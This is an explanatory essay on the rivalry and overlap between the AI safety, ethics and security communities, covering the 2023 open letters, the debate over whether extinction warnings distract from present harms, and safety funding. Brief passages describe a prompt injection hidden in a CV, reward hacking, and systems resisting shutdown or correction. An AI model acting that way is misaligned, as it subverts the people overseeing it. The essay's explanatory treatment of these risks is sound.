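# How the AI safety, AI ethics and AI security communities compete, complement each other or merge

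## The three communities and the ways they can relate

AI safety, AI ethics and AI security are three communities of researchers and advocates who work to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. The safety community studies how AI systems, especially very capable ones, might cause accidents or catastrophes or escape human control, and how to prevent this. The ethics community studies the fairness, accountability, transparency and social effects of AI, mostly of systems already in use. The security community protects AI systems from attackers, and protects people and states from attackers who use AI. Members disagree, sometimes bitterly, about whether the communities are rivals, allies or parts of one field.

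*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) traces AI safety and AI ethics to the ethics of technology, safety engineering and the social study of science. Both took shape as fields in the mid-2010s, as organisations began to put AI systems to practical use, while AI security builds on an older profession.

### AI safety

The worry behind AI safety is nearly as old as computing. In a 1960 essay quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly efficient machines might come to dominate people. Five years later, the mathematician I. J. Good suggested how this could happen. A machine that beat every human at intellectual work could design a better machine, since designing machines is intellectual work, and that machine could design a still better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". In *Intelligence Explosion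 Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) starts from Good's passage and asks how fast such a process might run.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) sets out the two claims on which it rests. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a highly intelligent machine could have making paperclips as its only goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, nearly every final goal gives a capable system reason to pursue the same few intermediate goals: staying switched on, gathering resources and preventing anyone from changing its final goal. If both claims are true, a system can be dangerous without malice, and people may lose the ability to correct it. Häggström, a mathematician who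 places his work mostly on the safety side, grants that neither claim is a theorem. The danger at issue is existential risk, the risk that AI leads to human extinction or to a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. "Alignment" is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend.

Many of the field's recruits came through effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, count it among the field's foundations, along with longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. In the typical path they sketch, a computer science student joins a reading group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and follows safety research on web forums in the evenings. The forums, careers advice, forecasting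 and prize competitions did for AI safety much of what departments and journals do for other subjects, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the result as an intellectual ecosystem outside academia. Safety researchers also publish at the large machine-learning conferences. They work mostly at AI companies, nonprofit institutes, a few university centres and, since 2023, government testing bodies.

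The paper that turned the philosophical worry into a programme for engineers came from researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. They listed five problems and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

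- *Negative side effects.* The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- *Reward hacking.* Its designers reward it for an office free of visible mess, so it disables its own vision.
- *Scalable oversight.* It cannot ask a person about every object, and must still learn to treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper.
- *Safe exploration.* It should try out ways of mopping without ever putting a wet mop in a socket.
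- *Distributional shift.* Habits that it learned in an office could be dangerous on a factory floor.

None of this requires a superintelligence, and Amodei and colleagues thought that talk of extreme scenarios often led to imprecise speculation. They wrote that they strongly supported work on privacy, security and fairness, but they treated accidents as a separate class of problem.

### AI ethics

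AI ethics developed around decisions that banks, courts, police forces and employers had already begun to hand to software. It draws on computer science, law, philosophy and the social sciences, especially science and technology studies, which examines how societies and technologies shape each other. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, contrast how safety and ethics researchers diagnose failures. When a system fails, a safety researcher tends to look for a badly specified objective. An ethics researcher tends to look at the institutions and data through which old inequalities enter the system, and to ask whose interests the objective served. Ethics researchers are therefore more likely to call for regulation or for giving the people affected a say.

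The best-known study in this tradition is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research. They collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and sorted the faces by sex and by a six-point scale of skin type that dermatologists use. They then ran the photographs through commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies faces as male or female. Overall accuracy was between 87.9% and 93.7%, but the error rate was 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. To check whether poorer photographs from the African parliaments explained the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru analysed the South African pictures separately, where the quality was high and skin types varied, and found the same pattern. A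 vendor could therefore have quoted an accurate overall figure that hid how poorly the product worked for darker-skinned women.

They presented the work at the new Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (now ACM FAccT, then FAT*). According to ACM FAccT, it first met at New York University's law school on 23 and 24 February 2018. It grew out of a workshop series more than four years old, and its organisers expected over 450 people. Its funders included the MacArthur Foundation, Google and Facebook Research. It joined the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society of computer scientists, in 2019 and took the name FAccT after the 2020 meeting.

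Three weeks before that first meeting, the ACM and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence opened another conference, on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), in New Orleans. It sold out at over 300 people, according to the retrospective *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018). Its call for papers covered fairness and the workforce but also "Controlling AI" and "Human-level AI". The sponsors listed in its *Program Guide* (2018) included two organisations from the safety side, the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. FAccT's founding announcement had no such mixture of ethics and safety.

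People in AI ethics work at universities, in company research teams, in civil-society groups and for regulators. They talk about bias, accountability, power and affected communities. They usually focus on harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance, exploited labour and deception.

### AI security

Computer security professionals assume they have an opponent. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) gives the field's basic vocabulary: an asset worth protecting, an adversary who wants to harm or misuse it, and a vulnerability that lets the adversary in. Defenders try to preserve confidentiality (outsiders cannot read secrets), integrity (they cannot tamper) and availability (they cannot stop the service).

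Adversarial machine learning is the branch of security that deals with learning systems. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates it to 2004, when researchers showed that a few careful changes to a spam email could get it past a filter while leaving it readable. An arms race followed. Spammers misspelled suspicious words and added innocent ones, and in 2005 they began putting the text inside images. Defenders responded with software that read text in images, and spammers added noise to the images to defeat it. *Wild Patterns* recommends anticipating attacks instead of reacting to them. Before releasing a system, its designers should write down what an attacker might want, know and be able to change, then simulate the attacks and fix the weaknesses they find. This process, called threat modelling, covers both "evasion", in which the attacker alters what a finished system sees, and "poisoning",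 in which the attacker corrupts the data it learns from.

Interest surged after 2014, when researchers showed that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice could fool the neural networks then transforming computer vision. The two authors complain that many newcomers thought the field began there and rediscovered what earlier researchers had long known.

The community has its own workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security, which reached its tenth edition in 2017, and a conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning. Its members work at universities, security firms, technology companies' security teams and government agencies. Biggio and Roli, for example, belonged to both the University of Cagliari and a company, Pluribus One.

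### One chatbot, three sets of questions

Buolamwini and Gebru note that algorithms already help decide who gets hired. Suppose a company uses a chatbot to read CVs, interview applicants by text and send recruiters a ranked list.

An ethics researcher would ask whether the chatbot ranks women, older people or people speaking a second language lower than other equally qualified candidates. She would also ask whether a rejected applicant can get an explanation, who is responsible for a wrong decision, and perhaps whether a company should interview people this way at all.

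A safety researcher would ask what the system has learned to pursue. If its developers trained it on recruiters' approval, it may have learned to write persuasive summaries, which is easier than finding good employees. The researcher would also ask how it handles an applicant unlike anyone in its training data, whether it takes steps nobody requested once it can send email and book meetings, and whether staff would notice and could stop it. The researcher might care less about this chatbot than about a far more capable successor with the same fault.

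A security specialist would ask who might attack a model that ranks job applications. An applicant could use prompt injection, hiding an instruction in white text in her CV that tells the model to rank her first. A thief might get the model to reveal other people's applications.

The three communities' concerns overlap. A chatbot that penalises a regional dialect has a fairness problem and, on one reading, a badly specified objective. Many people work on problems from more than one community, and where one community ends is disputed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on safety. Häggström recounts that only months earlier, Aaronson had believed "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, would count all work against harm from AI as safety, including work on bias and privacy. Others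 use the word only for work on catastrophic risks. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) separates the broad concept of AI safety from particular conceptions of it, some of which critics find objectionable. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) takes three of the five problems from 2016 and matches each to a real system to look for what the original framework left out. When Bo and colleagues surveyed researchers, they set aside the labels "ethics" and "safety" and grouped the researchers by whether their work was technical, sociotechnical, normative or about governance.

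Harding and Kirk-Giannini are right that the boundaries between the communities are more than a matter of terminology. The boundaries affect who reads whom, who counts as an expert and whom politicians invite. They also affect counts of the safety and security communities, because a paper on fooling image classifiers can be assigned to either.

### Competition, symbiosis, transfer and integration

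*Competition* means that one community's gain in money, attention or policy causes another's loss. In Häggström's simple model, two neighbouring fields draw on one pool of resources. If the pool is fixed, ethics loses whatever safety gains. If excitement about safety persuades funders that AI's effects on society deserve more money overall, the pool grows and ethics may gain too.

A fall in a field's absolute funding is much better evidence of competition than a fall in its share. If funders give ethics $60 million and safety $40 million in one year, then $80 million and $120 million in the next, the share of ethics drops from 60% to 40%, yet it has a third more to spend. A smaller share means less money only when total funding grows too slowly to make up the difference. Even a fall in absolute funding isn't proof of competition, because a recession could also produce it. One would want to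 find the cause, for instance a foundation that closed its fairness programme to pay for a safety programme.

Communities can also compete while budgets are rising. Ethics might have received $110 million without the safety boom, in which case it lost $30 million even in a year of growth. Testing that requires a comparison, for example with funders that the boom did not affect. Some resources are also fixed for a while. A parliamentary hearing has a limited number of seats for witnesses, so a smaller share means fewer seats.

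In *symbiosis*, the communities stay separate and one's success helps another. Growth in both at the same time is weak evidence of this, since a popular new product can expand every field that studies AI. Stronger evidence would be a benefit to one community that can be traced to another community's success. For example, legislators might pass a law because they fear catastrophe, and that law might also give job applicants a right to an explanation, which campaigners had previously failed to win. This example would not show symbiosis if the campaigners were about to win that right anyway.

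*Transfer* happens when one community adopts a method, document or norm that another developed. Evidence for it includes dates showing that the other community had it first, a citation, borrowed wording, or a person who changed jobs and took a practice along. The case for transfer is weaker if the two communities invented the practice separately, if both took it from an older industry, or if one borrowed only the name for a practice that has little in common with the original.

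*Integration* means that the communities come to share venues, authorship, funding and problems, so that the boundary between them fades. A shared venue alone is weak evidence of this. On the morning of 2 February 2018, the first AIES scheduled a session on value alignment and then one on bias and fairness, in the same room and with the same chair, but people may have attended only one. Papers with authors from both sides, joint grants and jobs open to either would be stronger evidence. Integration looks doubtful if all the joint work depends on a handful of people, or if one side's topics disappear after a merger, which would be closer to a takeover.

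These relations can coexist, because each pair of communities meets in several arenas. Safety and ethics might compete for newspaper space while safety researchers adopt ethics researchers' methods. Safety and security might integrate inside a government institute and leave ethics outside. One community can also help another without getting help in return.

The way researchers treat each other also doesn't show whether their communities are in competition or symbiosis, because those terms concern effects rather than conduct. Bo and colleagues cite a scheme by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh that describes four forms of engagement between ethics and safety researchers: radical confrontation, disengagement, compartmentalised coexistence and critical bridging. Two researchers can attack each other in public and both get grants because of the publicity. Researchers who are on excellent terms can still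 be applying for the same grant.

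## The 2023 open letters and the claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms

In the spring of 2023, two public letters brought the disagreement between safety and ethics researchers to newspapers and parliaments. Many ethics researchers replied that warnings of extinction take attention or resources away from present harms. This claim is partly empirical, and researchers have since tried to test it with experiments, search data and policy records.

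### The pause letter and the extinction statement

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March. Its signers called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and in a way that outsiders could verify. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. Laboratories and independent experts were to use the pause to write shared safety rules.

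The signers also wanted changes that would outlast the pause. Some came from AI safety's usual programme, such as tracking large pools of computing power and spending public money on technical safety research. Others were closer to the work presented at FAccT, such as audits, liability for harm that AI causes, and watermarks that identify synthetic media. The letter's first footnote cites a FAccT paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), which criticised the race to build ever larger language models, and then Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. By the end of March more than 2,000 people had signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The institute has since counted 31,810 signatures.

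The second text, published on 30 May by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, was a single sentence calling for the world to treat extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". More than 350 people had signed it when Goudarzi (2023) reported on it that day. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Bengio and his fellow Turing laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Dawn Song, the most cited scholar in computer security, also signed. No leader from Meta did. The sentence contains no policy, which helps explain how people racing one another to build AI could all sign it. In the press release, the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, mentioned misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks, but the sentence itself is only about extinction.

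### How ethics researchers answered

Gebru, Bender and two colleagues (2023) answered the pause letter on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They complained that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, and named three: companies exploit workers and take data without permission, synthetic media spread through the information system, and power collects in a few hands. They wanted laws that force companies to disclose their training data and hold them accountable for their products' outputs. They also wanted the people AI already affects to have a say, including gig workers, artists, migrants at automated borders and workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering chatbots' outputs.

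"None" is too strong, because the signers had asked whether machines should flood the world with propaganda, and watermarks and liability would do something about synthetic media. But Gebru and colleagues were right about the main demand, the six-month pause. The Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause would not extend to systems already on the market, so a content moderator, for example, would have kept doing the same work for the same pay.

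One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, told reporters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, which quoted her, also noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

When Hinton resigned from Google in May 2023 to warn about AI, Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, told Fast Company that his alarm drew attention from more pressing threats. Whittaker had left Google in 2019 after organising staff against a Pentagon contract. She told Context, a news service, that the industry had too much influence on current efforts to regulate AI, and that meaningful rules would come only from the demands of the people most at risk. After the extinction statement she called existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", as quoted by Häggström. Deborah Raji,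 who studies how to audit algorithms, complained that the science-fiction story pulled people away from tractable problems they could start on at once. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in June the editors of *Nature* also asked people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday while AI poses risks today.

This complaint predates the letters. A humanities scholar interviewed in 2022 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that stories about superintelligence are vivid and easy to tell, but that this doesn't make them a guide to where the greatest risk lies.

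### The distraction claim, premise by premise

Most people who made the claim simply asserted it. Written out, it needs at least three premises:

1. The attention, legislative time and money available for dealing with harm from AI are finite.
2. Warnings of extinction and campaigns against present harms draw on the same pool of them.
3. The warnings do not make that pool grow.

If all three hold, whatever the warnings win, present harms lose.

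All three premises are empirical, though hardly anyone would dispute the first. The second is less obvious than it looks. The neuroscientist Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in 2023 that institutions have limited attention and that people copy one another in deciding where to direct it. But they worried that attention to AI extinction would displace attention to climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. If they are right about what gets displaced, discrimination by algorithms might get no less attention than before. Häggström questions the third premise in his model of neighbouring fields, in which excitement about one field may persuade people that both matter.

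The second and third premises can also be true in one place and false in another. In November 2023 the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said they did not mean to play down bias or misinformation, and thought existing international processes and national governments could deal with those better. Because the agenda had only four places, a place given to one subject was not available to another. People searching Google face no such limit and can look up both subjects on the same afternoon.

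Anyone who concludes that the warnings should stop must also assume that the lost attention would have done more good elsewhere. No survey can settle that, because it depends on how likely catastrophe is and how bad it would be. Someone who thinks existential risk is imaginary will resent even a small diversion of attention, while someone who puts the risk at 10% may accept a large one.

### Companies and ideology

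Two other accusations often accompany the distraction claim. The first is that extinction talk serves technology companies. *Views on AI aren't binary* lists several ways it might do so. Warning that a product could end the world makes it sound powerful, which is good publicity and attracts investors. Executives who warn of the danger get invited to advise on it. They can call for regulation of future systems while the ones they sell today escape it, and questions about copyright and surveillance go unasked. Academics who talk about existential risk in good faith may also help the companies.

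Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna put this more harshly in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They contrast wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft by management software with what they regard as imaginary scenarios from corporate laboratories. A Religion News Service review of their later book quotes their slogan "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster", though Bender and Hanna grant that some signers are sincere. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* extends the complaint to optimistic predictions. The institute argues that the promise that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad humanlike abilities, will arrive soon already skews debates about AI's effects on society.

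Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, test these accusations by asking whether each supposed effect happened, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it diverts anyone from present harms. Investment in generative AI rose to $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure, but they think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, since it would have excited investors and frightened researchers at the same time. Executives do have great influence on AI policy, but so did executives in the tobacco and energy industries, who usually played risks down. A company that frightens the public also risks stricter rules.

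Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, and some of the evidence is thin. Swoboda and colleagues cite agreements that allegedly kept OpenAI's staff from warning regulators, and infer that the company preferred silence to talk of extinction. But a company could easily want its staff to stay silent and still welcome public talk of extinction. Corporate interests also vary, and at least one large AI company found the distraction claim useful. Meta's leaders did not sign the extinction statement, and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that speculative predictions should not crowd out current problems.

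The other accusation is about ideology. Gebru and colleagues called longtermism dangerous and described the Future of Life Institute as longtermist. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later grouped longtermism with six related movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism, under the acronym TESCREAL, and traced their connections to eugenics. Häggström reports Torres's conclusion that safety researchers who now want to slow AI down will rejoin the race once they believe they have solved alignment.

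Häggström concedes that the heads of the leading laboratories signed the extinction statement and kept racing, and that for years safety researchers hardly dared to propose a slowdown. But he objects to how Gebru and Torres argue. They quote Hinton as saying that digital intelligence is a more serious threat than bias, but leave out his next words, that bias and discrimination are happening now and "need to be confronted urgently". In any case, an idea's origins cannot show whether it is true or whether it takes newspaper space from other issues, though they can affect whether people trust one another enough to work together.

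### Replies from Häggström and from Sætra and Danaher

Häggström found that nearly all the demands to step back came from ethics researchers, though he had begun his essay expecting each side to accuse the other of stealing attention. Safety researchers objected to being told to keep quiet, but seldom to work on bias. This imbalance doesn't show that the ethics researchers are wrong, since the side losing attention would naturally complain more.

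His main reply is that the argument about distraction cannot replace an argument about the risk itself. He thinks critics rarely explain why they consider existential risk negligible. He also advises his own side to stop appealing to generations thousands of years away. People who believe AI could kill everyone now alive within years can simply say so, and longtermist arguments may make the danger sound less urgent than they think it is. He regards ethics and safety researchers as natural allies against "accelerationists", who want companies to develop AI with few restrictions.

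Sætra and Danaher, whom Häggström also cites, use ordinary risk management, which judges a risk by the probability of an event and its consequences. They imagine a chemical company that faces toxic spills now and the end of its carbon-intensive business later. Competent managers would plan for both, in proportion to each risk. They could also acknowledge a remote risk and decide to tolerate it for now. Sætra and Danaher recognise that some critics would refuse to chart risks this way at all, because choosing which risks to measure is a political act.

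The paper doesn't discuss a weakness in its analogy to a company. A company's board can move money from one problem to another, but no single body divides public attention between extinction and discrimination, so the sensible allocation the paper describes may never happen.

### AlgorithmWatch's case for other priorities

In 2025 AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decisions, published a more developed version of the distraction claim, Müller and Spielkamp's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They accept that long-term risks deserve attention and that near-term and long-term work could in theory inform each other, but they think this stops working when people use longtermist arithmetic.

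Suppose that 10 quadrillion people could live in the future, and that a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. The expected benefit is 10 billion lives, more than the number of people alive today. By this measure, no project against wage theft or wrongful arrest can compete, however well it works. Müller and Spielkamp object that the probabilities are personal guesses, unlike the measured frequencies of coin flips, and that the method has no place for rights that nobody may trade away. It also favours dangers with short causal chains that are easy to model. Human rights violations could weaken a democracy, which might then fail to cooperate against an existential threat, but Müller and Spielkamp think longtermists give that path much less attention than misaligned AI.

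This argument works against someone who decides by such sums. It doesn't apply to Häggström's worry about people alive today, which doesn't depend on future generations. How many funders and officials reason in the longtermist way is another empirical question, on which the paper offers mostly evidence of access. For example, a fellowship programme of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, placed a fellow with the American senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. That suggests influence, but Müller and Spielkamp don't identify any measure against present harms that the Senate dropped as a result.

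Their own programme includes assessments of how AI systems affect fundamental rights, tests of chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation in Germany and Switzerland, and reporting on data centres and the people who train AI. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* raises a different objection, that neither extinction nor the usual list of immediate harms adequately describes what AI may do to the global South. It gives the example of Kenya, which had misinformation wars before large language models existed.

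### Three experiments with 10,800 people

The most direct test of the distraction claim is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments, each with different participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

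Participants read either five headlines with their opening lines or none. One group saw only headlines about existential threats, another only headlines about immediate risks, and a third only headlines about benefits. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ between groups in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first study measured "capability", meaning how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, a described problem. Hoes and Gilardi suspected that this mixed two ideas, so the second study asked separately about "likelihood" within ten years and "impact" if the outcome occurred. The third study used all three measures. The table gives the effects of the existential-risk headlines. The adjusted p-values are corrected for testing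 many hypotheses, and values below 0.05 are conventionally considered significant.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
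| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made existential risk seem more plausible. Most ratings of immediate risks also rose slightly, and the only significant change in them was an increase. They should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those risks. Participants considered immediate risks more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

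The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly missed significance. It is the only result that looks like distraction, and the article's title doesn't reflect it. The third study provides better evidence because it was larger and each participant rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4 for the effect on impact. A fall of 0.42 points therefore looks unlikely, though a small one remains possible.

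Hoes does not seem to have wanted this result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes her announcement of the study, in which she called existential risk "sci-fi doom", and concludes that any bias she had would have favored the opposite result. An earlier experiment by Friedrich, which Häggström describes, had the stronger result that people who had first read about AI safety concerns gave more support to work on ethics problems.

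However, participants could give extinction and discrimination nine points each, whereas an editor with one front page has to choose between them. Participants also answered after seeing a single set of headlines, which cannot reproduce the effect of months of coverage. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is more cautious than the title, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

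### Which messages move people to act

A survey from October 2025 did force people to choose among warnings about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted to know which ones would lead Americans to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each of 1,063 respondents answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages.

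Jobs came first and children also did well. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth. The result is more credible because it disappointed Trippenbach and colleagues, who say early warnings of mortal danger had moved them to act. They now advise campaigners to focus on other themes.

Inequality, the theme closest to the AI ethics community's traditional concerns, also did poorly, so the result is not a victory for AI ethics. Trippenbach and colleagues remark that stories of AI bias can seem as remote from daily life as extinction. The method has limits, since it ranks messages against one another and the last may still persuade some people. Choosing a message in a survey is also much easier than writing to a senator. But if extinction warnings move the public so little, they probably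 don't use up most of its willingness to act.

### Grunewald's five strands of evidence

Surveys of the public cannot show what institutions do, but an analysis Grunewald published in December 2023 comes closer. Both Häggström and Swoboda and colleagues draw on it. Grunewald, who works on AI governance and places himself nearer to the safety side, looked at five kinds of evidence. He considered each weak, and concluded that the warnings had probably not reduced attention to present harms so far.

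President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came after months of headlines about extinction, yet it covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Members of Congress had also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and transparency. Grunewald counted the Bletchley summit as evidence for the distraction claim. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so it can't show what American policy contains now, but it still shows that the warnings did not keep present harms out of the order.

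Using Google search data from January 2022 onwards, Grunewald estimated how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 topics, people and organisations, most of them connected with AI ethics. He could not distinguish the effect from zero for ten of them. Interest in Bender and in the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, seemed to rise, while interest in "copyright" and "AI ethics" seemed to fall. He acknowledged that his model left out other likely causes, and "copyright" covers far more than AI. Newer data cast doubt on the idea that public interest in extinction surged. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite both letters and the summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose as news spread of a present harm, suicides linked to chatbots.

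*Followers.* Well-known ethics researchers gained Twitter followers at least as fast during the wave of media coverage of extinction risk as before it, and Whittaker's and Bender's follower counts jumped suddenly. This is probably the most dated of the five, since many academics have since left the platform.

Several ethics organisations won new grants from large foundations in 2023. Foundations often decide months in advance, so those grants could not show a slower change in priorities. Later funding figures are better evidence of one.

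Grunewald asked whether concern about climate change had displaced older environmental causes and found no clear sign of it. This part of the evidence is the least dated because it never depended on what happened in 2023.

### Newspapers, legislatures and budgets

The experiments and Grunewald's figures make the simplest form of the distraction claim doubtful, since people who hear about extinction do not, on the whole, stop caring about discrimination. But Whittaker and Raji were complaining mainly about what regulators and institutions would do. A minister who cares about both problems may still have time for only one bill, and there is much less good evidence about distraction of this kind.

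*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, still treats the distraction claim as unsettled. It accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence that extinction warnings don't distract individuals, but leaves open how they affect institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

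Examples from politics point both ways on whether extinction warnings distract from present harms. The Bletchley summit's agenda prioritised extreme risks. But a House of Lords committee called fears of extinction exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Politicians who repeat the distraction claim have evidently heard the warnings without being swayed by them. These cases are too few to show a general pattern, and each was chosen to make a point.

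A better test would follow the same institutions over time. One could count newspapers' stories about wrongful arrests or biased hiring software before and after 30 May 2023, and compare newspapers that covered the extinction statement heavily with those that barely mentioned it. If the first group's coverage of present harms fell relative to the second's, that would be good evidence of distraction, provided the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. Parliamentary questions and committee hearings would allow a similar comparison.

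## Where the money comes from and whether one community's gain is another's loss

Funding is easier to trace than attention, because foundations announce many of their grants. Announcements from 2025 and 2026 show a wide and growing funding gap between AI safety and AI ethics. It is harder to establish whether safety's growth has reduced funding for ethics, since the two communities get most of their money from different donors.

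### How philanthropists built AI safety

When Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, universities had no programmes in AI safety. A few private donors, including the investor Peter Thiel, paid for the institute's work. Campos and Schiff explain in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that no applicant had a degree in the subject, so the field's funders had to be unusually willing to take chances on unproven people. The funders also paid for the institutions the field lacked: online courses, forums, conferences, and training programmes such as SERI MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors for six months.

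Larger sums arrived in the 2010s. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. A year later Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the grantmaking organisation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, started a programme on risks from AI. By 2023 it had given the field $330 million.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues argue that the field's community-building and its research reinforce each other. A rich donor can speed this up, because grants pay for careers advice and prizes that attract researchers, who then apply for grants. Ahmed and colleagues single out the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, whose Future Fund put a great deal of money into the field in 2022. The fund dissolved when his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt, but the community continued. The paper covers only the safety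 community, so it leaves open whether that community's growth took money from other fields.

The growth has since accelerated. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. It expects its 2026 total to pass $1 billion. Its largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy, is to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, $68 million over three.

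Most of this money comes from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* estimates that Coefficient Giving will make about $1 billion in AI grants with the foundation's money in 2026. Smaller funders include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Governments also contribute, and Müller and Spielkamp mention the Alignment Project, which the British and Canadian AI institutes back together with companies and philanthropists.

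### Who pays for ethics and security

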